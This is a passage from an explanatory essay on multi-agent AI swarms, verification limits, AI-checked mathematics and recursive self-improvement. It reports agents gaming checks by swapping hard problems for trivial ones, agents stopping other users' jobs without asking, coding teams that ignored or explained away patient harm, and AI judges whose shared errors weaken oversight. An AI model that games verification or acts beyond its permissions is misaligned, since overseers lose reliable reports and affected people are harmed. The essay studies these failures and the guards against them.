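Once a planner has divided up the payroll program, the worker that handles tax is given little more than the tax rules and the format of the pay records. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an account of Cursor's own swarm, Lin (2026) suspects that this limited context helps more than working in parallel does. An agent that does the whole job alone has to keep track of both the goal and the current detail, and over a long run it tends to lose track of one of them. Cursor's design leaves all planning to planners and all coding to workers.

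The workers also need a shared record of what the others have done. For software, this is a version control system, which stores every saved change (a commit) and lets each agent fetch the latest version. Git, the most common system, locks parts of the record while it saves a change. This works well for one developer, but hundreds of agents saving changes at the same time block one another.

If two agents change the same lines of code at once, they create a merge conflict, and somebody has to choose between the versions. In an earlier Cursor swarm, which built a web browser, an integrator agent resolved these conflicts, but The Decoder reports that it caused more bottlenecks than it removed. Somebody also has to decide whether the assembled program is finished, and the programmer Simon Willison describes a judge agent that did this at the end of each round of work.

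Conflicting ideas are harder to spot than conflicting lines of code. Suppose one planner counts paid breaks as hours worked and another doesn't. Their files never conflict and each part passes its own tests, but the payslips are wrong. Lin calls this "split-brain" design and considers it the old swarm's biggest coordination failure.

### Cursor's two swarms and SQLite

Fortune (2026) reported in January that the browser Cursor's swarm built was buggy and incomplete, and that such long runs were expensive. In July, Lin compared the old swarm with a redesigned one. Each had to write SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch in the programming language Rust, using 835 pages of documentation. Both used the same models and had the same amount of time. Cursor scored the results on tests that the agents did not know existed, then checked the code for cheating.

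After four hours, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. The new swarm did better with every combination of models, and all its versions later reached 100%. The designs differed even more in how they worked, as the runs with the model Grok 4.5 show.

| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
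| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the worst-affected file. The high commit rate mostly reflected agents redoing and undoing each other's work. Cursor had built a version control system that can handle about 1,000 commits a second, whereas the browser swarm had peaked at about 1,000 an hour. But the new Grok swarm made only about 1,000 commits in two hours, so speed can't explain its success here. More likely, the agents collided less because each part of the program had a clear place.

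Strong models could partly make up for the old design, but only with much more code. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old swarm eventually passed every test, using 64,305 lines of code compared with the new swarm's 9,908. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner, the old swarm reached 97% with about four times as much code as the new one used to reach 100%.

The costs varied more than the quality. The new swarm cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles and $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. Planning cost roughly $1,200 with GPT-5.5 and $930 with Opus. Nearly all the saving came from the workers, which cost $9,373 with GPT-5.5 and $411 with Composer. Lin infers that a large project needs a frontier model at only a few points, such as when the task is first divided.

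Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared agent teams and found almost the opposite for web research. Teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator, whichever company's models they used. The difference may come from the tasks, since a planner can specify exactly what a database function must do in advance, but an agent searching the web has to judge each page as it finds it.

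Lin's figures are Cursor's own account of its product. The gap in the number of conflicts is large enough to be good evidence that one swarm can do much better than another with the same models. The figures don't show which change helped, because Cursor changed the version control, the review steps and other things together. They also don't show that a swarm beats one agent. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone on the same task but graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusion from them. SQLite's code is also public, so the models had probably read it in training. A payroll program for a particular company would be a harder test of planning.

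### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams whose members work separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. Single agents already failed 53.4% of the time in these tests, so no team could fail even twice as often. The figures therefore can't mean that teams gave 17.2 or 4.4 times as many wrong answers.

The researchers estimated the figures from the tokens in the records of the agents' work, to measure how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate created. For wrong answers, Kim and colleagues give a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3 between teams and single agents. On their overall averages, teams of separate agents failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times the single agents' rate. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same as single agents. The larger figures did not predict a team's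 success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

A coordinator can still stop errors from spreading, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of how. Suppose three workers each do one part of a task, each part is wrong 10% of the time, and one wrong part spoils the whole. The chances of success multiply, as they did for the steps of a purchase in Ding and Wang's example, so without checks the task fails 27% of the time, 2.7 times as often as one worker doing one part. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, each part is wrong only 2.5% of the time, and the task fails 7% of the time. But a single agent doing all three parts, with the same error rate and no checks, would also fail 27% of the time. So the benefit comes from the checking, which a single agent could also do if it could recognise its own mistakes.

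Kim and colleagues' separate agents had no such check. Coordinators caught some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator. But letting agents in coordinated teams also talk directly to each other introduced other mistakes. These agents misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for teams with only a coordinator.

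### Copies that all choose the same door

The similarity of copies makes their agreement weak evidence, and it also causes problems when they should spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each sent a request to one of several services, and at most eight requests could succeed. Groups running on five different models left capacity unused even after their members shared a record of past successes.

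The researchers remedied this by giving each agent in a group a different number. They then used the same set of numbers and prompts twice, changing only which agents were grouped together. In two of the models, each service's overall share of choices was about the same both times, but the groups whose members had different numbers did markedly better. People in a group already differ from one another, but with copies, someone has to supply a difference or the agents have to learn to create one.

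In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn to coordinate through training. They trained small language models in teams of four with no leader, roles or fixed turns. Each agent could send messages and decide when to read those it received. In one task, each agent searched its own copy of a branching maze for an exit at one of 27 dead ends. All the agents saw the doors in the same order, so agents that could not communicate tended to start with the same door. The trained agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished. Taking away their messages lowered their success rate by 19 percentage points.

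### Teaching agents to share

In Jha and colleagues' other task, each agent received a number from 1 to 99, written as a word, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all the numbers in order. The researchers rewarded the whole team with

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × u)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and u is the share of its token allowance that the team used. A team that succeeded with half its tokens therefore scored 0.875. For each problem, eight teams tried separately, and training made the behaviour of the better teams more likely and that of the worse teams less likely.

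Four-agent teams learned to solve 93% of new problems. Most settled on a simple routine in which each agent announces its number once, before reading anything. Teams trained to imitate successful teams solved only 35%. Teams whose agents were each rewarded for their own answers solved 13%, because agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and withhold their own. Economists would call this a public goods problem. The successful teams developed their own routines, but only after people had chosen a reward that made sharing worthwhile.

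Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives instructions for repeating this experiment in about five hours for roughly $50. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *TRL* (2026), gives the results. Over 75 rounds of training, the success rate rose from 6.6% in the first five rounds to 82.3% in the last five, while the tokens used per team fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems (81%). An untrained team that made eight attempts and kept the best reached 37.5%, using about 103,000 tokens per problem.

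These gains can't show that a team is more capable than one agent. A single agent that had all four numbers would sort them itself, so the task measures communication. The maze is a better test, since any agent could find the exit alone. Jha and colleagues compared their maze teams with separate agents that each had the same amount of training and the same token allowance. Six agents that could talk beat six separate ones by about seven percentage points. With four agents, the advantage was too small to rule out chance. They did not try one agent with the whole team's allowance. An agent with 8,192 tokens usually could not search the entire maze, but one with four times as many might have done much better.

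Learned coordination also worked less well in large teams. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded 95% of the time, an agent in a team of four has all the numbers with probability 0.95³, or 86%. In a team of sixteen, the probability is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. The trained teams still beat the alternatives by a wide margin with eight agents, but all of them struggled with sixteen.

This work gives some support to Sutton's bitter lesson, which Jha and colleagues cite. But their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and they trained each version only once. In the maze, training gave no clear advantage over separate agents unless the models first studied examples that people had prepared. The Chinese company Moonshot has trained a far larger model, Kimi K2.5, to split tasks among parallel subagents. Jha and colleagues mention it as a way to save time, which is different from solving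 more problems with the same total number of tokens.

### When nobody on the team is responsible

A team of AI agents can coordinate well enough to finish a program and still make a choice that one of its members would not have made alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. In one task, each agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

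No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that treated only 27 patients, all of them correctly, would cost on average

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between patients and money. Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

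Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that somebody else will call for help. Coders often kept to their own part and never tried the finished program on real data. When they did see that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to leave the problem to others or explain it away. The estimated overall gap fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether anyone on the team had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. One weakness is that another Claude model judged these behaviours from the transcripts, and it knew how each run had ended. The explanation fitted much less clearly in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

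Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any file, with a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve. It brought the sepsis teams up to about the level of a single agent. The safety lead made testing and repairs more common. The written statement had almost no effect on either and seems mainly to have made agents more cautious. Caution raises this score even without better coordination, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case, so the safety lead's effect is better evidence that coordination improved.

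### One agent for each person

Unlike the sepsis team, which had a common goal, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user and had to share something scarce. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers shared a queue for releasing code, patients needed urgent places in a full clinic calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking. The table compares one agent that served everybody with teams whose agents could message each other. The percentages are shares of the best possible result, except in the clinic setting, where they are the share of urgent patients seen in time without the displaced appointment being lost.

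| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

With the food orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

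The failures differed by setting. With the computing budget, agents in larger groups often did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. With the shared orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not read the message before paying. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without a messaging tool (81%) than with one (70%), because they could already leave notes in the patients' records and the messages added little.

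The remedies were specific to each problem. In the computing-budget task, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when a lead told the others to rank jobs by value. In the ordering task, the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed cases with this block, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them without it. Giving a lead sole control of payment made almost no difference.

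Part of the loss comes from representing several people, and a laboratory running a swarm of agents on one problem would avoid that part. But the agents would still share chips and files, and they could still fail to act or to read their messages.

### Stronger models or better design

The evidence on design is more direct, because researchers can change the design while keeping the model the same. In the clinic, three added instructions told agents not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on what they heard about a patient from other callers, and to book before ending the call. These raised Sonnet 5 teams from 65% to 92%, well above Opus 5 teams without the instructions and also above a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone. Only some of this advice concerns coordination, and the single agent might have improved with it too.

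Teams of stronger models achieve more. According to Fortune, one person involved credited the browser project to advances in the underlying model, and Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every kind of team. It is less clear whether stronger models lose less by working together. On the computing budget, Opus 5 teams reached nearly half of what one Opus 5 agent achieved, while Sonnet 5 teams reached little more than a third. The strongest model lost the most in the sepsis task but the least with the news articles, where it lost 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Srinivasan and colleagues see no clear trend and warn that how a model behaves on its own doesn't predict how it will behave in a team. When Cursor used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in its swarm, the model fell into runaway spirals, so the company went back to GPT-5.5.

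Training models to work in teams may help stronger models more than weaker ones. *Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined reinforcement learning with teams of models in assigned roles. PettingLLMs' *Benchmark Results* reports that this kind of training improved coding scores by 1 to 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2 to 10 points for one with 8 billion. On planning puzzles, the largest gain was at least 87 points for both sizes. Training a separate specialist for each role usually worked better than having one model play them all, at least for coding, so the learning here built on a division of labour that people had chosen.

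With present methods, coordination depends on both engineering and learning, and a stronger model is not a reliable substitute for a good design. Someone still has to decide who is responsible for the whole product and what the agents must read before they act. The small trained swarms suggest that this could change, since agents can learn from a shared reward how to divide the work. To test this, researchers would need to train a large model this way and compare it with Cursor's planners and workers on a real project. As a control, they would give a single agent the same project and the same total number of tokens.

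## Whether results can be checked as fast as they are produced

Jha and colleagues could teach small teams to cooperate because they knew the answer to every problem and could reward the teams that found it. In research, nobody knows the answer in advance. If a swarm makes a million attempts, something has to pick out the good ones. If it often picks wrongly, more attempts eventually stop helping.

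### One right answer in a hundred

Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A perfect verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so the model can keep trying until an answer passes. The chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − 0.99^N, which reaches 99% at about 460 attempts.

Now suppose the verifier also passes 2% of wrong answers. In 10,000 attempts, about 100 answers are right and all of them pass, along with about 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers are right, and that proportion would be the same after a million attempts.

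Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If the user picks one accepted answer at random, the chance of getting a right one after N attempts is

S(N) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as attempts increase, so the product can't exceed a/s. Here a is 0.01 and s is 0.0298.

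| Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Verifier passes 0.1% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 32% |
| 460 | 99% | 90% | 34% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 91% | 34% |

With ten attempts, the verifier's flaws hardly matter, but they matter more as attempts increase and problems get harder. If the model solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the verifier in the third column, which passes one in a thousand wrong answers, gives a ceiling of 9% instead of 91%. The ceiling stays the same only if the verifier's error rate falls as fast as the model's success rate.

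A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. If a right answer earns £1 and a wrong one costs £1, a person relying on the 2% verifier loses about 33p on average for each answer they accept.

### Ten thousand tries at a maths problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had small language models answer each question up to 10,000 times, then measured how often a correct answer appeared and how often automated methods selected one. On 128 problems sampled from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of them in 100 attempts and for 98.44% in 10,000. But a user needs a single answer. When a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) chose it, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

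Giving a model more attempts helped where a program could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, 250 attempts raised the share that one model solved from 15.9% to 56%, compared with a record of 43% for a single attempt. However, the same tests were used to identify a successful fix and to grade it, so any wrong fix that passed them counted as a success.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used a benchmark's original tests to select programs and a longer, hidden set to grade them. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if compute was free. They exempted proof checkers, which do not pass wrong proofs.

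The models in both studies are old, and newer ones need far fewer attempts at such tasks. But when stronger models make mistakes, tests are less likely to catch them. Iyengar found that, across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

Accepting some wrong programs does little harm when the task is easy. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of the accepted programs are right. If it is right only 1% of the time and the same share of wrong programs pass, only about 3% of the accepted programs are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematical reasoning. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more often that answer was wrong. Language models acting as judges underestimated how often accepted answers were wrong.

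### Judges with the same blind spots

An obvious remedy is to add a second verifier, but the benefit depends heavily on how much the two verifiers' errors overlap. Suppose each passes 2% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, only 0.04% of wrong answers pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are right in the example above rises from a third to 96%. If half the wrong answers that pass the first verifier also pass the second, that share rises to only about half.

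Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is greater between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when they come from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities improve. If that trend continues, AI judges will become less independent of the models they judge just as people come to rely on them to check work that humans cannot.

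Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to 500 problems from MATH fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised final success by up to 4.8 percentage points. Voting amplifies the majority judgement, so it helps only where most of the judges are right.

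Combining different kinds of judges can work better, though not reliably. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers' judgments into one score. In Iyengar's comparison, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right on 86–93% of the MATH problems, against about 81% for the AI judges. On GPQA it was right on about 43%, worse than a single judge. A team would need some problems from its own field with known answers to find out which method to use.

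Even using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge on grading tasks, and the two kinds were wrong in the same places. The cause is uncertain. People disagreed about some of the grades, so some of the apparent shared errors may be defensible answers that the human raters did not give.

More compute makes a checker better, up to a point. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one part of a system proposes errors in a mathematical solution and another decides whether each error is real. As the first part broke solutions into finer pieces, the system caught more of the wrong solutions, but the improvement then levelled off. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which used an AI verifier to look for flaws in economic theory arguments, points out that failing to find a flaw doesn't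 prove a claim correct. If the model that proposed a flawed lemma and the model that checked it share the flaw, the lemma passes the check.

Such errors do more damage when later work builds on them. *NOVA* (2026) models a system that stores the results it accepts and learns from them, so wrong results influence what it tries next. Genuine discoveries become rarer as the easy ones run out, while a verifier with a fixed error rate keeps accepting wrong ones. In the running example, a third of new entries are right when the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, but only 5% are right when its success rate falls to 0.1%.

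### The economics of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that production by AI agents will grow with compute, but that people's capacity to check it will not, because it depends on human time and experience. The scarce resource is then verification, and it limits how much of the output has real value. Their main quantities are these:

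| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cost to automate (c_A) | The cost of having an agent do a task, which falls with compute and accumulated knowledge |
| Cost to verify (c_H) | The cost of having a person establish that the agent did it properly |
| Measurability gap (Δm) | The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check |
| Verifiable share (s_v) | The part of agents' work that people can afford to check |
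| "Trojan Horse" externality (X_A) | The harm to others from unchecked work that meets its measurable targets but not its real purpose |

Suppose a company's reviewers can check 100 reports a day. If its agents write 1,000 reports a day, the verifiable share is 10%. If more compute lets them write 10,000, the share falls to 1%. The company is tempted to use the 9,900 unchecked reports anyway, because it keeps the savings while customers or the public bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output and little real benefit.

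They also expect that fewer people will be able to check results. People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the experts it will later need.

Catalini and colleagues argue mainly against the economist Pascual Restrepo. In his model, once AI can do every task that growth depends on, growth follows compute, and human workers "won't be missed". Catalini and colleagues reply that people will still be needed as verifiers. They reject the shortcut of having AI check AI, because the AI doing the checking has the same blind spots as the AI being checked.

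The research on AI judges supports that last point, but only as a matter of degree. In the two-verifier example, a second verifier that shared half of the first one's errors still raised the proportion of right answers from a third to a half. Many verifiers, such as compilers and laboratory instruments, aren't models. They have faults too, but those faults don't come from the text the agent was trained on.

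People also don't have to check everything. If 1% of a huge batch of reports were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, whether the agents wrote ten thousand reports or ten million. But sampling doesn't show which of the unchecked reports are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, ten million reports would include 100,000 wrong ones, which might be tolerable for product descriptions but not for prescriptions.

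The most important assumption is that the cost to verify stays tied to human limits. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that better tools could lower it by condensing what agents did into signals an expert can read quickly. Since they wrote, the cost has fallen sharply in one field.

### Mathematics after cheap proof checking

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It has essentially no false positives, so a model working with Lean is in the "perfect verifier" column of the table above, where more attempts keep improving the results. Running the check takes almost no effort. The laborious part used to be translating an ordinary proof, which skips the steps mathematicians find obvious, into a form Lean can read.

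AI has made this part fast and inexpensive too. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into some 13 million lines of code in 11 days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026), a mathematician at the Sorbonne, describes translating research-level results in about two days each, using $200-a-month subscriptions. Cheaper models write most of the code and get about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest.

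Computers can now check proofs that were hard to check by hand. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It had problems that he believed he had fixed, and it grew to more than 500 pages. The proof-checking software Lean confirmed it in November 2026. The startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof no single person had fully understood, into a form that a computer can check, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Human review, which Catalini and colleagues treat as the source of trust, was less reliable here than checking by computer.

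Work is also easier to divide among agents when results are easy to check, because a planner that can check every piece doesn't need to trust the agents that produced it. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the solutions, confident that each piece is correct.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often were solved in the six months to December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

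OpenAI's model settled how fast a computer can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps for two n-by-n grids. By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true limit to be 2. The model proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. It first found a method that reaches 9/4, and several mathematicians soon re-proved this result in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the method. A 111-page paper of 24 November then showed that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

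By 5 December, outsiders had rebuilt the Lean proof of the second half and run it through two separate checkers (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). Helfgott's proof had gone 13 years without the same checks.

Still, easy checking can't be the whole explanation for these results. Proof checkers were already in serious use in 2020, when a large team began a 19-month project to verify one of Peter Scholze's theorems, but no wave of solved problems followed. The models also improved between that project and these results.

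The kinds of results AI has produced also suggest that people can trust AI mathematics that isn't easy to check by eye. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A single counterexample is often simple to confirm, so if people could trust only results that were easy to check by eye, counterexamples should make up most of the AI results.

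Much of the new mathematics also came without a formal proof. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew that month contained a sign error and had no Lean version. That error rate is lower than at many human journals, but the withdrawals show why a cautious mathematician should build first on the papers with complete Lean proofs.

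### Whether the right statement was proved

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, given certain axioms and assumptions, as Lee (2026) notes in *(auto)formalization, but why*. Lean cannot check whether that statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone translating Helfgott's theorem, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The resulting theorem would be worthless, but Lean would accept its one-line proof, since any such odd number n equals (n − 2) + 1 + 1.

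An agent might make such a change deliberately to get its work accepted, like the agents at the simulated mathematics conference that swapped hard problems for trivial ones. Armstrong guards against this by having the key statements written in Lean first and then frozen, so the agents working on the proofs can't alter them.

Someone must still read the frozen statements, which is far less work than reading the proofs. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed for the October results as a whole that the formal statements matched the original problems.

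The formal version can also cover less than the paper. The Lean proof about matrix multiplication covers only programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's main theorem also allows division. Maier explains that the exponent is probably unaffected, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change it for infinite number systems.

Sometimes there is no single right statement to compare with. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous, and that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. In the payroll example, a formal proof would not reveal that the union agreement was out of date.

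### Proteins and patients

In biology, a candidate has to pass an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. For each of five targets, some proteins showed evidence of binding. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

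An 11% success rate is high enough to be useful when each design can be tested. If every design has the same independent chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test only 40 to be 99% sure of finding at least one that binds. At a success rate of 1%, it would need to test about 460. A better model therefore reduces the number of tests a discovery takes, even though it doesn't speed up each test. This favours scale, and a simple comparison of how fast results are produced and how fast they are checked leaves it out.

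A drug that binds to its target still has to reach the right tissue and help patients without harming them, and each requirement needs its own experiment. More laboratories can test more candidates at once, but they can't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

Google DeepMind researchers quoted in Clark's newsletter expect AI scientists to be "bottlenecked primarily by physical resources and empirical validation", not by a shortage of promising ideas. They propose a market for running experiments, so that the best ideas get the scarce equipment.

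AI may speed up some of this checking by running the laboratories. Clark describes SciUniverse, a benchmark of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, such as preparing samples, pressing pellets and interpreting measurements. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3% of the tasks at about $41 per task. At that success rate, the experiment is itself an imperfect check, since a failed result may mean either that the protein doesn't bind or that the agent mishandled the sample.

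### What could check research taste

Research taste is the ability to tell which problems are worth working on and which approaches are likely to succeed. The matrix multiplication paper shows that this is different from being right. While proving its main theorem, the model also proved that any circuit that checks whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Mathematicians had wanted such a result since the 1970s, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it until two outsiders read the paper, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. Lean could check whether the argument was correct, but that check would not have shown that the result mattered.

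djbinder uses mentions in papers as a proxy for importance, while the list of "top 500" problems that Leech and colleagues mention reflects AI models' assessments of importance. Both proxies depend on what people have already written. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson places more weight on what comes after a proof. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could use them to do new things. By that standard, a result's importance is verified by later research, which takes years.

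Expert ratings are faster, and a company could train a model to predict them. But experts disagree, and a model trained to earn high ratings may learn only what sounds promising.

The remaining option is to compare a model's choices with how things turned out. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model picks the better of two research directions 60% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. It needs about 200 comparisons to detect that difference reliably. A team can run 200 tests of a program in minutes, but a laboratory that makes ten major research decisions a year would need 20 years to collect 200 comparisons, even if it always learned which option was better. Normally it does not learn this, because it pursues only one option. The laboratory could use past decisions instead, but the model has probably read how they turned out.

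Business strategy and public policy have the same problem more severely. Some research decisions are easier, because a small experiment can stand in for a large one. A company that trains language models can try an idea on a small model first, and scaling laws give it some indication of what to expect from a large one.

### Whether a larger model can supply its own checks

Models write proofs, tests and experimental plans, so people who expect superintelligence from scale can argue that verification is another skill that improves with compute. OpenAI's first ten major results, announced in the summer of 2026, support this argument. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens and that the same model then translated its arguments into formal proofs. Nobody had to trust the model to solve the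 problems or translate its arguments correctly, because Lean would have rejected a bad proof in either case.

People wrote the proof checker Lean, so it did not come from scale, and a larger model doesn't need a larger proof checker. Superintelligence in mathematics therefore needs a proof checker as well as compute, but one already exists and takes few resources to run. Compute can supply most of the remaining work, apart from deciding whether the formal statement is the intended one.

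Ding and Wang argue that a model working on a protein or a drug trial lacks information about the world. It can reduce the number of experiments needed by designing more informative ones, but it can't deduce a result that depends on facts nobody has recorded.

Slow experiments would not necessarily prevent superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define it by comparison with tens of thousands of human experts, who have to wait for the same cells to grow. An AI system that chose its experiments better could outperform them even if it spent most of its time waiting. It would have more trouble with the example of solving in one year what takes the experts ten. If eight of those ten years go on trials that nobody can shorten or skip, even the fastest possible system would need at least eight years.

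## Whether automated AI research can speed itself up

AI research runs its experiments on chips, so it doesn't have to wait for cell cultures to grow or five-year trials to finish. AI systems already write much of the code and help interpret the results. If better AI speeds up this research, the things it produces should all arrive sooner, including better training methods, better-organised swarms and more efficient verifiers. Most forecasts of an early superintelligence rely on this feedback.

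Automated AI research that speeds itself up is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for different things. In a July note for METR (2026), two researchers report that some people apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a loop that runs without people. The two researchers avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is and whether it could sustain an acceleration by itself.

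### When the loop speeds up

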